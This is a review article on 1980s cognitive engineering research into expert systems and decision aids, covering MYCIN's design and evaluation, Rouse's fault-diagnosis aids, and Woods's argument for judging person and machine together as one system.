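# Early cognitive engineering studies of expert systems and intelligent decision aids

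## What expert systems were and how they were judged

An expert system is a computer program that solves problems in a narrow field by applying knowledge taken from human experts, usually in the form of if-then rules. Researchers built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s for tasks such as working out the structure of molecules and choosing antibiotics, and the technique spread into industry and hospitals in the 1980s. Cognitive engineering combines psychology and engineering to study how people think and act when they work with complex equipment. In the 1980s and 1990s, its practitioners studied how expert systems affected the work of the people who consulted them. They also studied decision aids in general, which include any tool that helps a person decide, whether or not it proposes a solution.

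Much of what people expected from expert systems came from MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan, Stanley Cohen and others developed at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise physicians on treating serious infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter in the project's history, defines an expert system as a program meant to solve complex problems as well as an expert, reason in a way people can understand, and accommodate new knowledge.

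The Stanford group first planned a program that would watch physicians' prescriptions and warn about inappropriate ones, drawing its data from three separate Stanford computers. But such a program needed expertise in choosing antibiotics, and with that expertise it could also give consultations, in which it would ask questions, receive answers and offer a conclusion. This new plan was attractive partly because a physician would type in the data, so nobody had to link the three computers.

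### How a consultation runs

MYCIN had two main parts. The knowledge base held the facts and rules about infections, and the inference engine was the general machinery that applied them to a patient. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* (van Melle, 1978) reproduces one rule, which is roughly that if the organism stains gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is bacteroides. The version described in *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) had 200 such rules, and by 1978 there were almost 500.

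The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Physicians could attach their own certainty factor to an answer they were unsure of. Lacher explains the arithmetic in *Stanford Certainty factor Algebra*. When a rule's conditions are joined by "and", the program takes the certainty of the least certain condition and multiplies it by the rule's certainty factor to get the certainty of the conclusion.

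MYCIN mostly used backward chaining, starting from a goal and looking for the facts that would settle it. The lecture notes *Rule-Based Expert Systems* summarize the procedure. If the program already has the fact it needs, it uses that fact. Otherwise, it finds a rule that would conclude the fact and tries to establish each of that rule's conditions in the same way. If no rule helps, it asks the user.

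A small invented example shows what this does to the person at the keyboard. A technician has a water pump that delivers no water, and a program with four rules:

1. If the motor has power, and the motor is not turning, then the motor has seized (0.8).
2. If the panel lamp is lit, and the fuse is intact, then the motor has power (0.9).
3. If the motor is turning, and the outlet pressure is low, then the impeller is worn (0.7).
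4. If the motor casing is hot, then the motor has seized (0.5).

The goal is to find the fault. Rules 1, 3 and 4 are relevant, and the program tries rule 1 first. Its first condition is that the motor has power. Rule 2 can determine that, so the program turns to rule 2, whose first condition is about the panel lamp. No rule can determine the lamp's state, so the program asks the technician whether it is lit, and the technician answers yes. The program then asks whether the fuse is intact. The technician thinks so and enters 0.8. The program takes the lower of the two values, 1 for the lamp and 0.8 for the fuse, and multiplies it by 0.9 to get 0.72 for the motor having power.

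The program then returns to rule 1 and checks whether the motor is turning. It is not, which gives 0.72 × 0.8, or about 0.58, for a seized motor. Rule 3 requires a turning motor, so the program drops it and skips its question about outlet pressure. The last question, from rule 4, is whether the casing is hot. It is, which adds a second piece of evidence worth 0.5. The program combines the two by adding half of the difference between 0.58 and 1, which gives 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.79. It then prints that the motor has seized.

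The program asked each question because a rule needed the answer, and the rules fixed the order. A technician working alone would probably have looked at the motor first. MYCIN worked the same way but asked more questions, about fifty before it printed its hypotheses. Clancey and Letsinger (1981) remark in *NEOMYCIN* that the questions seemed to jump at random from one hypothesis to another.

Suppose the technician can see a rag wound tightly round the pump shaft. None of the four rules mentions rags, and the program asks no question that would let the technician report it. The program will still reach 0.79 for a seized motor.

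The builders did give users a way to inspect a program's reasoning. A physician facing a question could type WHY to see the rule MYCIN was trying to apply, and WHY again to see the rule above that one. HOW worked in the other direction, showing where an established fact had come from. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how the program kept a tree of its goals, recorded which rules had succeeded or failed under each, and used that tree to produce its explanations. In the pump example, typing WHY at the fuse question would display rule 2, and typing it again would display rule 1.

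MYCIN's answers to WHY questions are useful for following the program's steps but much less useful for deciding whether a rule deserves belief. Clancey and Letsinger give a MYCIN rule under which alcoholism in a patient of at least 17 with bacterial meningitis counts as evidence for a particular bacterium. The age condition stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. The medical reason for the rule is that alcoholics breathe in their own secretions and carry organisms from the mouth to the lungs. MYCIN stored neither reason, so users could not retrieve them by asking WHY repeatedly. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that such rules are compressed versions of underlying models of disease, and that only those models can justify them. Gaines, in *Designing Expert Systems for Usability*, adds that a trace explains little when many partial inferences feed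 one conclusion, unless it also ranks those inferences.

The workshop paper *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition of certainty factors contradicted the formulas for combining them. This seems to have mattered little in practice, because MYCIN's decisions depended mostly on the content of its rules. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the project's history, Clancey and a colleague named Cooper varied the certainty factors over a wide range and MYCIN's decisions on meningitis hardly changed.

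### The MYCIN evaluation

Most expert systems of the period were tested only on informal trial cases. *The Problem of Evaluation* names only MYCIN and PROSPECTOR, a program from the research institute SRI International, as principal examples of formal testing. The MYCIN group ran past cases through the program and had experts score the answers. The group argued that patients' outcomes were not a suitable standard, because some patients die under the best treatment and others recover under the wrong one. MYCIN's answers therefore counted as correct when they agreed with the experts', even if both were wrong.

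Two early studies on blood infections each found an approval rate of about 75%. The group was disappointed because it wanted a majority of experts to approve the advice in at least 90% of cases before anyone used the program on patients. But the group did not know how a human specialist would have scored. The evaluators also knew they were judging a computer, and some of their comments were about the proper place of computers in medicine.

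Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) fixed both problems in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from the records of a county hospital, including at least one viral, one fungal, one tuberculous and one bacterial case. MYCIN's only input was a detailed written summary of each case that ended before treatment began. Five faculty specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, all at Stanford, prescribed treatment from the same summaries. Together with MYCIN's prescription and the treatment the patient had actually received, this gave ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all hundred prescriptions, in random order and a uniform format, without knowing that a program had written some of them. They rated each as equivalent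 to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, of 80 | Cases with majority approval, of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
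| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

Yu and colleagues write that MYCIN was rated higher than any human prescriber. This is true on the first measure, by two ratings out of eighty. On majority approval, MYCIN tied with the county hospital's physicians, although those physicians had relied on combinations of broad-spectrum drugs. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN seems to have chosen about as well as good specialists on these ten cases. Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as the study's main limitation.

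Evaluators disagreed so often that 65% was not a low score for an expert, according to a later analysis by Reed Letsinger, a graduate student on the project. Two evaluators chosen at random agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. For 53 of the hundred prescriptions there was no two-thirds majority either way, so nobody could have reached the 90% that the group had once hoped for.

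This was a careful study, and its design met the builders' needs by keeping prejudice about computers out of the scoring and rating human specialists on the same scale as the system.

### What a score on past cases leaves out

Before MYCIN received a case in the study, people had already taken the history, examined the patient, ordered the laboratory work and written it all up. Nobody used the program while caring for a patient. Clancey and Letsinger, who were rebuilding MYCIN as a teaching program, saw that it could interpret a culture of spinal fluid, but the user first had to think of meningitis and order the culture. The user also had to understand MYCIN's questions. Gaines points out that the questions in expert systems use specialist terms, which users may not understand as the designer meant them. In a clinic, a misread question would lower the quality of the advice, but the 1979 scores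 could not reflect this.

The evaluators judged MYCIN's choice unacceptable in 28 of 80 ratings. In a hospital, the physician who asked for a recommendation would have to notice if it was bad. If the resident, who scored 45% alone, followed every recommendation from MYCIN, which scored 65%, he would also score 65%. He would score higher if he overruled MYCIN only where it was wrong, and lower if he tended to overrule it where it was right. The study measured the resident and the program separately, and those two scores are not enough to determine how well he would do with MYCIN's help.

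The builders knew that testing with users was still to come. *The Problem of Evaluation* lists nine stages in the life of an expert system, with a test of the program's decisions at stage four and a test of its acceptability to intended users at stage five, and acknowledges that "essentially no" systems had formally reached stage five. It argues that if users reject a program that has passed the test of its decisions, the cause must lie elsewhere, such as in the wording of the dialogue or in the terminal. This reasoning is open to objection because it assumes that the program's decisions will be equally good in any setting, but the advice depends on what the user enters, and the treatment depends on what the user does with the advice.

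Unusual cases were also missing. The ten patients were hard to diagnose, but all had infectious meningitis, which was within the program's field. According to Clancey and Letsinger, MYCIN had only two infections to consider and no rules about other causes of the same findings. Engineers called this weakness brittleness, a system's tendency to fail, often without warning, on cases its designers did not anticipate or model properly. Compton, Preston and colleagues give the stock example, which they suspect is apocryphal, in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*. A program concludes from laboratory results that a male patient is pregnant, because no rule states that only women become pregnant. MYCIN's age condition on alcoholism was added by hand after someone noticed a similar gap.

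A good test score gives limited protection here because, as Compton and colleagues observe, it means that errors will be few but doesn't show what they will be, when they will occur or how much they will matter. To address this, they had the program issue a warning whenever a case contained a value outside the range it had previously met on the same path through its rules. When they rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand, the warnings caught every error, but about 40% of cases produced needless warnings. In larger trials with simulated experts, the warnings caught many errors but missed others.

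In the early 1980s the psychologists Erik Hollnagel and David Woods responded differently, proposing that person and machine be treated as one unit, a joint cognitive system, and judged by their combined performance. With MYCIN, for example, the physician has to suspect meningitis and order the culture, and the program interprets the result. If the physician suspects influenza instead and sends a patient with meningitis home, the unit has failed, but MYCIN's score is still 65%. The boundary of the unit is partly a matter of choice. *Work with technology* notes that an investigator often has to include training, management and software design as well as the people in the control room.

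These questions became pressing in the 1980s because the programs were spreading beyond the laboratories that had built them. Wyatt, of University College London, attributes much of this spread to EMYCIN, a tool that let others write their own rules for MYCIN's inference engine and led to widespread experiments in universities and companies. Buchanan, in *Expert Systems*, saw many opportunities for intelligent programs aboard NASA's space station. Mistakes in such places would be expensive, and the users would not have written the rules themselves.

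Human factors engineers, who fit equipment to the people who operate it, took up the subject, as did psychologists who studied diagnosis and problem solving. Medical informaticians came to it as builders, and some had spent years on programs such as INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic system for internal medicine. In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied technicians using an expert system for troubleshooting.

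## Laboratory experiments on computer aids for fault diagnosis

About ten years before Roth and colleagues published their study of technicians working with an expert system, William Rouse, an engineer at the University of Illinois, began experiments on a much simpler computer aid. It kept track of which parts of a system could still be faulty. It held no expert rules, and the person chose every test and named the fault.

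The U.S. Army Research Institute, which sponsored much of the work, wanted better ways to train mechanics. Knerr, Simutis and Johnson (1979) report in *Computer-Based Simulations for Maintenance Training* that 42% of the armored-vehicle parts one brigade-sized unit handed in for repair over a year were working. Establishing that a part was sound took 1.5 hours on average, only 0.8 hours less than repairing a broken one. Army schools taught a fixed sequence of steps for each piece of equipment, which was of little use on an unfamiliar machine. Rouse assumed that some diagnostic skills are common to all equipment, and he wanted to know whether people could learn them from "context-free" problems, meaning networks of components that represent no real machine.

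### How the aid worked

In Task 1, the simpler task, a terminal displayed up to 49 numbered components in a grid. Lines connected them from left to right in a new random pattern for each problem, and one component had failed. A component produced a 1 only if it was working and all its inputs were 1; otherwise it produced a 0. The person could see the final outputs at the right-hand edge and test any line between components.

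A reading of 1 clears the component that produced it and everything leading into that component, because a fault anywhere upstream would have turned the reading to 0. A reading of 0 means that the fault is in that component or upstream of it. The aid drew these inferences after every test and put an X over each component it had ruled out. It could also rule out some components before the first test, using the final outputs. In a problem that Knerr and colleagues reproduce, components 45, 48 and 49 had final outputs of 1. This cleared them and components 39 to 42, which fed them, and the aid could then continue backward through the network.

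An invented example with eight components in a single chain shows the effect of each test. The final output is 0, so any of the eight could have failed. The person can test any of the seven connections between them. Suppose the fault is in component 6.

| Connection tested | Reading | Components the aid crosses out | Components still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | None | 1 to 8 |
| Between 4 and 5 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
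| Between 6 and 7 | 0 | 7, 8 | 5, 6 |
| Between 5 and 6 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

This strategy is called half-split search, because each test divides the remaining possibilities in two. With eight components, three tests always find the fault, because they narrow the possibilities to four, then two, then one. A chain of *n* components needs log₂ *n* tests, rounded up. Someone who starts at the left and checks each connection in turn would need six tests to find this fault, and seven if it were in component 7 or 8. Checking in order takes about 4.4 tests on average over all eight positions. In a chain of 49 components, halving takes at most six tests, while checking in order can take 48.

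The aid filled in the last two columns of this table and never suggested anything for the first. A person could still check the connections in order, and the aid would cross out one component at a time. In a branching network, the best test is harder to find than the middle of a chain, because the person has to trace lines to see which components each test would clear. Crossing out components leaves fewer lines worth tracing.

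This division of work is very different from that of a MYCIN consultation, in which the program selected the questions and the physician answered them. Rouse's aid would have been no better than the four-rule program at detecting the rag around the pump shaft, but the technician who saw it could have pulled it off immediately, because the aid did not require him to answer anything first.

### What the experiments found

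Knerr and colleagues summarize five experiments. The later ones used two further tasks, Task 2 and FAULT. Task 2 added feedback loops, which sent an output back to an earlier component, and a second type of component, which gave a 1 if any of its inputs was 1. FAULT simulated real equipment, including a turboprop engine, using a printed diagram and a display of symptoms and gauges.

| Experiment | Participants | Practice | Later test | Effect of having practiced with the aid |
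|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineering students | Task 1 with 9, 25 or 49 components, at their own pace | Task 1 | Better unaided work |
| 2 | Engineering students | Task 1 with 49 components and a limit of 30, 60 or 90 seconds | Task 1 | None |
| 3 | 40 fourth-semester aircraft maintenance trainees | As in experiment 1 | Task 1, unaided | Better unaided work |
| 4 | 48 first-semester aviation mechanic trainees | Task 1 | Task 1 and Task 2, unaided | None on Task 1; less time but no fewer tests on Task 2 |
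| 5 | Fourth-semester aircraft maintenance trainees | Tasks 1 and 2 | FAULT, three items of equipment | Cheaper repairs |

Without help, people found faults in small networks fairly efficiently, but as the networks grew, they used increasingly more tests than the minimum. The aid reduced the number of tests during practice in the first experiment and improved performance during practice in the third and fourth. Rouse, who reported the first two experiments in 1978, adds that the aid substantially reduced the number of mistaken diagnoses because it did the bookkeeping. In Task 1, for example, it put an X over components that earlier readings had cleared, which made it hard to name one of them by mistake. People could still guess among the remaining components.

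The first experiment gives less clear evidence than the table suggests about whether people became better at diagnosis or only better at using the aid. Half of the students worked with the aid first and then without it, and the other half did the reverse. After the switch, the aid no longer affected the number of tests. Knerr and colleagues conclude that the students who started with the aid had learned something that they retained without it. But the result would be the same if the other students had practiced enough to stop needing the aid. The third experiment is better evidence because it examined only transfer from aided to unaided work, and trainees who had practiced with the aid did better on unaided work.

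Under time pressure, practice with the aid no longer carried over to unaided work. In the second experiment, a clock on the display counted down, and most people could solve a problem of this size in 90 seconds but found it very difficult in 30. Rouse describes the strategies people adopted under forced pacing as "fairly brute force", and Knerr and colleagues suggest that people in a hurry take in less information, including what the aid displays. If this is right, such an aid would teach least during an urgent repair, although it might still help get the repair done.

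The first-semester trainees in the fourth experiment also did not transfer the benefit to unaided work on Task 1, even though they worked at their own pace. Knerr and colleagues think the trainees may have used the aid to make the task easier without trying to understand why components were disappearing. On Task 2, those who had practiced with the aid at first performed worse than those who had not, but later performed better. Knerr and colleagues have no explanation for this reversal. The experiment is an early sign that an aid that trains one group of users can help another group only while they are using it.

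The fifth experiment is the most relevant to maintenance. In FAULT, every action had a price based on the time and parts it would use, except that gauge readings were free. Trainees had to make the repair as cheaply as possible. On one sample display, the engine will not light, and the gauges show low fuel flow and normal oil pressure. The user has paid $1 each to check two connections, $27 to test the tachometer generator on a bench and $199 to replace it. Trainees who had practiced on the abstract networks with the aid made cheaper repairs than those who had practiced without it. They ordered fewer bench tests and looked at the gauges more often. The aid seems to have improved their diagnostic habits, since the abstract networks contained no engines, gauges or prices.

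The research program went beyond these five studies. Georgia Institute of Technology's *Human Problem Solving Performance in Fault Diagnosis Tasks*, a set of progress reports that Rouse wrote after moving to Atlanta in 1981, mentions ten experiments and four attempts to model how people search for faults. In *Measures of human problem solving performance in fault diagnosis tasks*, Henneman and Rouse (1984) analyzed 30 measures of ability, cognitive style and performance from two experiments with simulated and live equipment. They found that the measures reduced to three distinct dimensions of performance, including errors and inefficiency. A single score can therefore leave out a lot about performance, since a person can use very few tests and still name the wrong part, or find the right part after many unnecessary tests.

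### Why people wasted normal readings

Knerr and colleagues give one specific reason for the extra tests, which is that students had difficulty using readings of 1 efficiently. They don't report the size of this effect, but an example shows how it could lead to extra tests. Suppose a network has two final outputs, one reading 0 and the other 1. Six components contribute to the first output, and four of those six also contribute to the second. The reading of 1 rules out those four, so only two components could be faulty. Someone who concentrates on the 0 and traces its lines backward will start with all six components as suspects.

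A 0 gives the person a path to follow, whereas a 1 only rules out possibilities, and the person has to trace its lines and remember the result. The aid did the tracing and remembering, and it may also have taught some people to do both themselves. That would fit the more frequent use of gauges in the fifth experiment, because a normal gauge reading also narrows the search.

Rouse, Rouse and Pellegrino (1980), in *A Rule-Based Model of Human Problem Solving Performance in Fault Diagnosis Tasks*, described people's choices of tests with a ranked list of rules of thumb. The model agreed with those choices somewhat over 90% of the time, across 118 people in one task and 36 in another. People did not seem to be testing at random, and a fairly short description of their habits can account for most of what they did without assuming that they calculated the best available test.

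Morris and Rouse reviewed the wider research on troubleshooting in 1985 and also concluded that performance declines as systems become more complex or time becomes shorter. They found that teaching people the theory behind a system was not an effective way to train troubleshooters. They concluded that the most effective way to make sure someone follows a particular strategy is to turn it into a procedure. A procedure can be relied on only for the kinds of fault its author had in mind, which limits how far this conclusion can support a program that dictates each step.

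### Aids for faults nobody has seen before

Wan Chul Yoon and John Hammer, at the Atlanta research center that Rouse had directed, worked on the faults that such procedures leave out. In *Aiding the operator during novel fault diagnosis* (1988), they call a fault novel if the operator has never met it on the job or in training. The operator cannot recognize the symptoms and has to reason from causes, working out how each part affects the next. Their aid had a qualitative model of the system, which represents how components affect one another without exact quantities. On request, the model could be changed to reflect the operator's hypothesis, so that person and computer could reason about the same possible fault.

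Their second paper of that year, Yoon and Hammer (1988), in *Deep-reasoning fault diagnosis*, compares four kinds of help from such a model. Consider, as an invented illustration, a pump that should be filling a tank through a valve:

- The aid can predict normal behavior. With the pump running and the valve open, the level in the tank should rise.
- It can combine the operator's observations into an account of actual behavior. The readings together show that liquid is leaving the tank and none is entering.
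- It can point out the differences between the two, such as a level that should be rising and is falling.
- It can compare the observations with a hypothesis. If the operator suspects that the valve has stuck shut, the aid can work out that the level should then stay constant, which does not match a falling level.

Diagnostic performance improved by almost a factor of two with the second and third kinds of aid. This large effect suggests that operators had trouble combining separate readings into a picture of what the system was doing. Yoon and Hammer do not attribute the same gain to predictions of normal behavior alone, or to checks on the operator's hypothesis. The usefulness of such a check depends on the operator first thinking of a promising hypothesis, which may be the hardest part of diagnosing a novel fault.

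Yoon and Hammer's aid did more reasoning than Rouse's, but it still left the diagnosis to the operator. Kim, Yoon and Choi (1997) restate the case for this arrangement in *A Symptom Bookkeeping Aiding for Fault Diagnosis in Dynamic Systems*. They argue that an aid that supplies information lets people stay in command of the task and their own strategy, while more intrusive automated reasoning does not. They also acknowledge that such an aid is passive, so its information has to arrive at the right time and in a form that suits how people actually search.

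### From students to working technicians

Abstract networks were useful to experimenters because nobody could have prior knowledge of them, but this also makes it risky to apply the results to people who have repaired one type of engine for years. Hunt (1981), in *Human Pattern Recognition and Information Seeking in Simulated Fault Diagnosis Tasks*, a thesis from Rouse's group, distinguishes symptomatic search, in which a person recognizes a pattern of symptoms and goes directly to a likely cause, from topographic search, in which the person follows the connections between components. Task 1 drew new random connections for every problem, so people had no patterns to learn and could only search topographically. According to the Georgia Institute of Technology reports, Hunt's model, which included both kinds of search, matched half of people's actions exactly and used the same rules as they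 did about 70% of the time. Experienced technicians may depend heavily on symptomatic search, so an aid for tracing connections could help them much less.

The networks also gave perfectly reliable readings, but complex equipment rarely gives clear indications of failure, as Baran (1982) points out in *Effect of Test Result Uncertainty*, a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology. Baran had 64 people work on a simulated electronics problem under one of four conditions. The tests were always correct, had a 25% error rate, called good components bad 50% of the time, or called bad components good 50% of the time. Performance with perfect tests differed significantly from performance in each of the other conditions. Those three did not differ significantly from one another, so the direction of the errors had no detectable effect.

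Baran studied people's own performance, but unreliable readings would be a particular problem for a bookkeeping aid that treats every reading as certain. Suppose component 3 in the chain of eight has failed, and a bad contact produces a false 1 between components 4 and 5. The aid crosses out components 1 to 4, including the faulty one. The next two tests, between 6 and 7 and between 5 and 6, both correctly read 0, which leaves only component 5. The mechanic removes it and sends a working part for repair, the mistake the Army wanted to reduce. A person who kept the records himself might also be misled, but he could remember that the first contact had felt loose.

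*Individual differences and the effects of an information aid* reports two experiments in which working Dutch naval engineers from the control centers of frigates diagnosed unfamiliar faults. In the first, the number of problems they solved correlated strongly (0.85) with how much they knew about the system. This suggests that a general diagnostic skill of the kind Rouse was trying to train, if it exists, is of limited use without knowledge of the particular ship. In the second, a simple help facility that made up for missing knowledge of the system substantially improved the engineers' problem solving. Information aids can therefore help working engineers as well as students, although this one supplied facts about the equipment, whereas Rouse's kept a record of the search.

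These results leave open how a mechanic would use such an aid in a motor pool or on a flight line. The prices in FAULT were imaginary, and students were told to keep their spending low. A mechanic under orders to get a vehicle moving may reasonably replace a suspect part before proving it is faulty, even if he knows how to run the cheaper test. Knerr and colleagues warn that the Army's false removals probably reflected pressure from commanders, people assigned to the wrong jobs and high turnover, as well as poor training.

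## The argument for judging person and machine together

With Rouse's bookkeeping aid, the mechanic made the diagnosis, but many builders of expert systems followed MYCIN and had the program produce the answer. David Woods argued in *Cognitive Technologies* that such a program can be a poor aid even if its answers are usually right. He worked at the Westinghouse research center in Pittsburgh, and his paper appeared in an issue of *AI Magazine* dated 1985, although later writers often date it 1986.

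Woods described a "hypothetical computer consultant" and reasoned about how it would affect its user, rather than testing a real program. The session runs like a MYCIN consultation, and at the end the user either acts on the machine's solution or overrides it. Its builders consider it successful if its solutions are usually correct, the standard used in the MYCIN evaluation by Yu and colleagues. Woods left readers to judge how closely real products fitted this description, but he noted that people had built expert systems this way and that commercial pressure favored building more.

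### How a good problem solver can be a poor aid

A program that can work out an answer still needs someone to supply the facts and act on the result. Designers usually leave both jobs to the user, as MYCIN's builders did when they had physicians type in the data. The user then becomes a data gatherer, who answers the machine's questions, and a solution filter, who can only accept or reject its solution. Woods describes the design problem as "how to use the human as an interface between the machine and its environment".

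The machine therefore controls the session. Woods writes that machine control can seriously harm both the user and the performance of the whole system. His evidence comes from other kinds of work, including a report on a steel mill and a study of health complaints among people who worked at video displays. These sources don't establish that the same would happen in a consultation, though the worry is reasonable.

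The user also has to work out what the machine's answer is. A diagnostic program typically prints several possibilities with a number beside each, and the top one is not always the one to act on. If a program gives influenza 0.6 and meningitis 0.3, a physician should probably deal with the meningitis first, because missing it could kill the patient. According to Woods, the numbers often support only a ranking, but the display makes it easy to treat the differences between them as meaningful. In the pump example, the 0.79 for a seized motor came from combining rules of thumb, and nobody had checked whether motors with this score had seized 79% of the time.

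The best-known part of the argument is the responsibility-authority double bind. The user answers for the outcome and can overrule the machine in principle, but may not be able to in practice. A technician who wrongly overrules the program has to explain why he ignored an expert system that his employer paid for, whereas if he follows a wrong answer he can cite the program's advice. Woods expects some people in this position to always reject the machine's output, perhaps by looking for reasons to call it unreliable, and others to give up their responsibility and follow it whatever the circumstances. People who refer a problem to a human specialist avoid the bind because they generally hand over the authority and the responsibility together.

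Woods cites earlier reports of the double bind with simpler decision aids and with industrial automation. But its severity must depend on the employer as well as on the program. A hospital that never penalized a physician for a reasonable override would reduce the double bind without changing the program.

Even a user who feels free to overrule the machine has to know when to do it. Woods found that researchers knew very little about how well people filter another decision maker's solutions, or how much expertise they need to do so. The user might notice that an answer looks odd for the type of problem, or remember that the machine tends to fail in this situation. Otherwise the user can solve the whole problem independently and compare answers, but then the machine has saved no work. Woods takes an example from Finegold's 1984 account of programs that lay out integrated circuits. The program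 lays out the whole circuit but leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer who has to connect them does not know why the program put anything where it did, so he has to rethink the layout from the beginning.

The last premise concerns loss of skill. People learn to diagnose by diagnosing, so someone who spends years typing in readings and accepting answers may lose the ability to notice a bad one, or never acquire it. Good explanations could help, but Woods had seen commercial developers hesitate to provide them. Some feared that competitors would reconstruct their rules from the explanations, and others that a technician who learned too much would leave and compete with the company. Woods supports the worry about skill with a 1981 statement by the Council for Science and Society and with similar questions about automated control, but he gives no measurements of anyone's diagnostic skill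 before and after using an expert system. This is the least supported of his premises, though loss of skill would also take the longest to show up in a study.

Woods concludes that such a pair is unlikely to do better than the machine alone and may do worse. He therefore wants designers to judge person and machine together, as the joint cognitive system he and Hollnagel had proposed, and to aim for a pair that does better than either could alone.

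### Two decision makers in series

Adding a competent person can lower a machine's score, as simple arithmetic shows. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modeled the pair as two decision makers in series, with the machine deciding first and the person then deciding how to respond. They used signal detection theory, which describes how people and instruments tell a signal from background noise.

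The theory separates two things that affect how well someone filters answers. Sensitivity is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The response criterion is the amount of evidence the person requires before accepting or rejecting an answer, given the consequences of each kind of mistake. Two technicians with equal sensitivity can behave differently if one rejects an answer at the slightest doubt and the other only when it is plainly absurd.

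Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine gives the right answer in 80 of 100 cases. The user accepts 90% of the right answers, and after rejecting any answer, right or wrong, solves half of those cases alone. The user therefore accepts 72 right answers, rejects the other 8 and solves 4 of those cases alone, so person and machine together get 76 of the 80 cases right. Their total for all 100 cases depends on how many of the 20 wrong answers the user rejects.

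| Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | Recovered after rejecting a right answer | Recovered after rejecting a wrong answer | Pair's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72 | 4 | 1 | 77% |
| 40% | 72 | 4 | 4 | 80% |
| 70% | 72 | 4 | 7 | 83% |

One user rejects 40% of the machine's errors, yet the pair scores exactly the same as the machine alone. Another rejects 10% of both the wrong answers and the right ones, and so cannot tell them apart at all.

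The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d prime"). Here it is z(*H*) − z(*F*), where *H* is the share of right answers the user accepts, *F* is the share of wrong answers they accept, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. The three users in the table have d′ values of 0, about 1.0 and about 1.8.

Making the middle user more suspicious would lower the pair's score. Suppose he keeps the same sensitivity but changes his criterion so that he accepts only 70% of right answers. He now rejects about 69% of the wrong ones, almost as many as the best user in the table. But right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one, so he also rejects 24 right answers in every 100 cases, and the pair's score falls to 75%. He would do better to become more trusting. If he accepted 97% of right answers, he would catch only about a fifth of the errors, but the pair would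 score just under 81%, about the most his sensitivity allows. Helping users see which answers are wrong is therefore much better than telling them to be careful.

The illustration assumes that the user solves half of the cases he rejects, whether the machine's answer was right or wrong. That may be too optimistic, because cases the machine gets wrong may be hard for people too. If the user could solve only a quarter of those cases, he would have to reject 80% of the machine's errors for the pair to do as well as the machine alone. Sorkin and Woods allowed for this overlap by treating the person and the machine as watching partly correlated sources of noisy information.

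Sorkin and Woods studied alarms in factories, cockpits and power plants. An automated monitor raises an alarm, and the operator checks the data and confirms or dismisses it. Engineers normally set the alarm's threshold to give the best detection and false alarm rates for the monitor by itself. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best performance for the monitor and operator together. In another invented case, 1,000 readings include ten real faults, and the operator has time to check 50 alarms and judges each of those correctly.

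| Threshold | Faults that set off the alarm | False alarms | Monitor's errors (missed faults plus false alarms) | Faults the operator confirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Medium | 9 | 20 | 21 | 9 |
| Loose | 10 | 200 | 200 | 2 or 3 |

The medium threshold is the best for the operator and monitor together, although an engineer who looked only at the monitor's errors would choose the strict one. The operator can easily dismiss twenty false alarms but cannot find a fault that never set off the alarm. The loose threshold catches every fault but is the worst of the three, because the operator runs out of time after checking about a quarter of the alarms. It could be the best if the operator were less busy. The best threshold therefore depends on the operator's workload, which a test of the monitor alone would not measure.

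Robinson and Sorkin published a related model, the contingent criterion model, in 1985. Bartlett and McCarley (2017) describe it in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*. The machine reports that a signal is present or absent, and the person then judges the evidence by a criterion that depends on that report. The person needs less evidence to decide that there is a signal after a "yes" than after a "no". When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best criterion is (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the probability of a signal given the machine's report. If 90% of the machine's "yes" reports are correct, the criterion after a "yes" is 1/9, so the person should agree unless what he sees is more than nine times as likely without a signal as with one. In experiments, people move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough.

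Woods concludes from these models that the machine's output is more useful as evidence to weigh than as a solution to accept or reject. He adds that this evidence quickly loses value if the machine is biased toward or against reporting an event, even if it is a sensitive detector. In the alarm example, three in four alarms are real under the strict threshold, but fewer than one in twenty under the loose one.

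### What human advisers do

If giving solutions is a poor way to advise, good human advisers should do something else. Woods's main evidence comes from two papers that Alty and Coombs published in 1980 on face-to-face advice to university computer users. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser was firmly in control. He asked for specific information, thought it over and offered a solution, explaining little about how he had reached it. This usually solved the immediate problem, but often not the underlying one. For example, a researcher might ask for more storage space and get it, when the underlying problem was a program that wrote thousands of unnecessary files.

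In the more successful sessions, an experienced computer user with a task of his own consulted a specialist in the local system. They shared control, worked out together which facts mattered, and used them to define the problem better. Each went somewhat outside his own field to do this.

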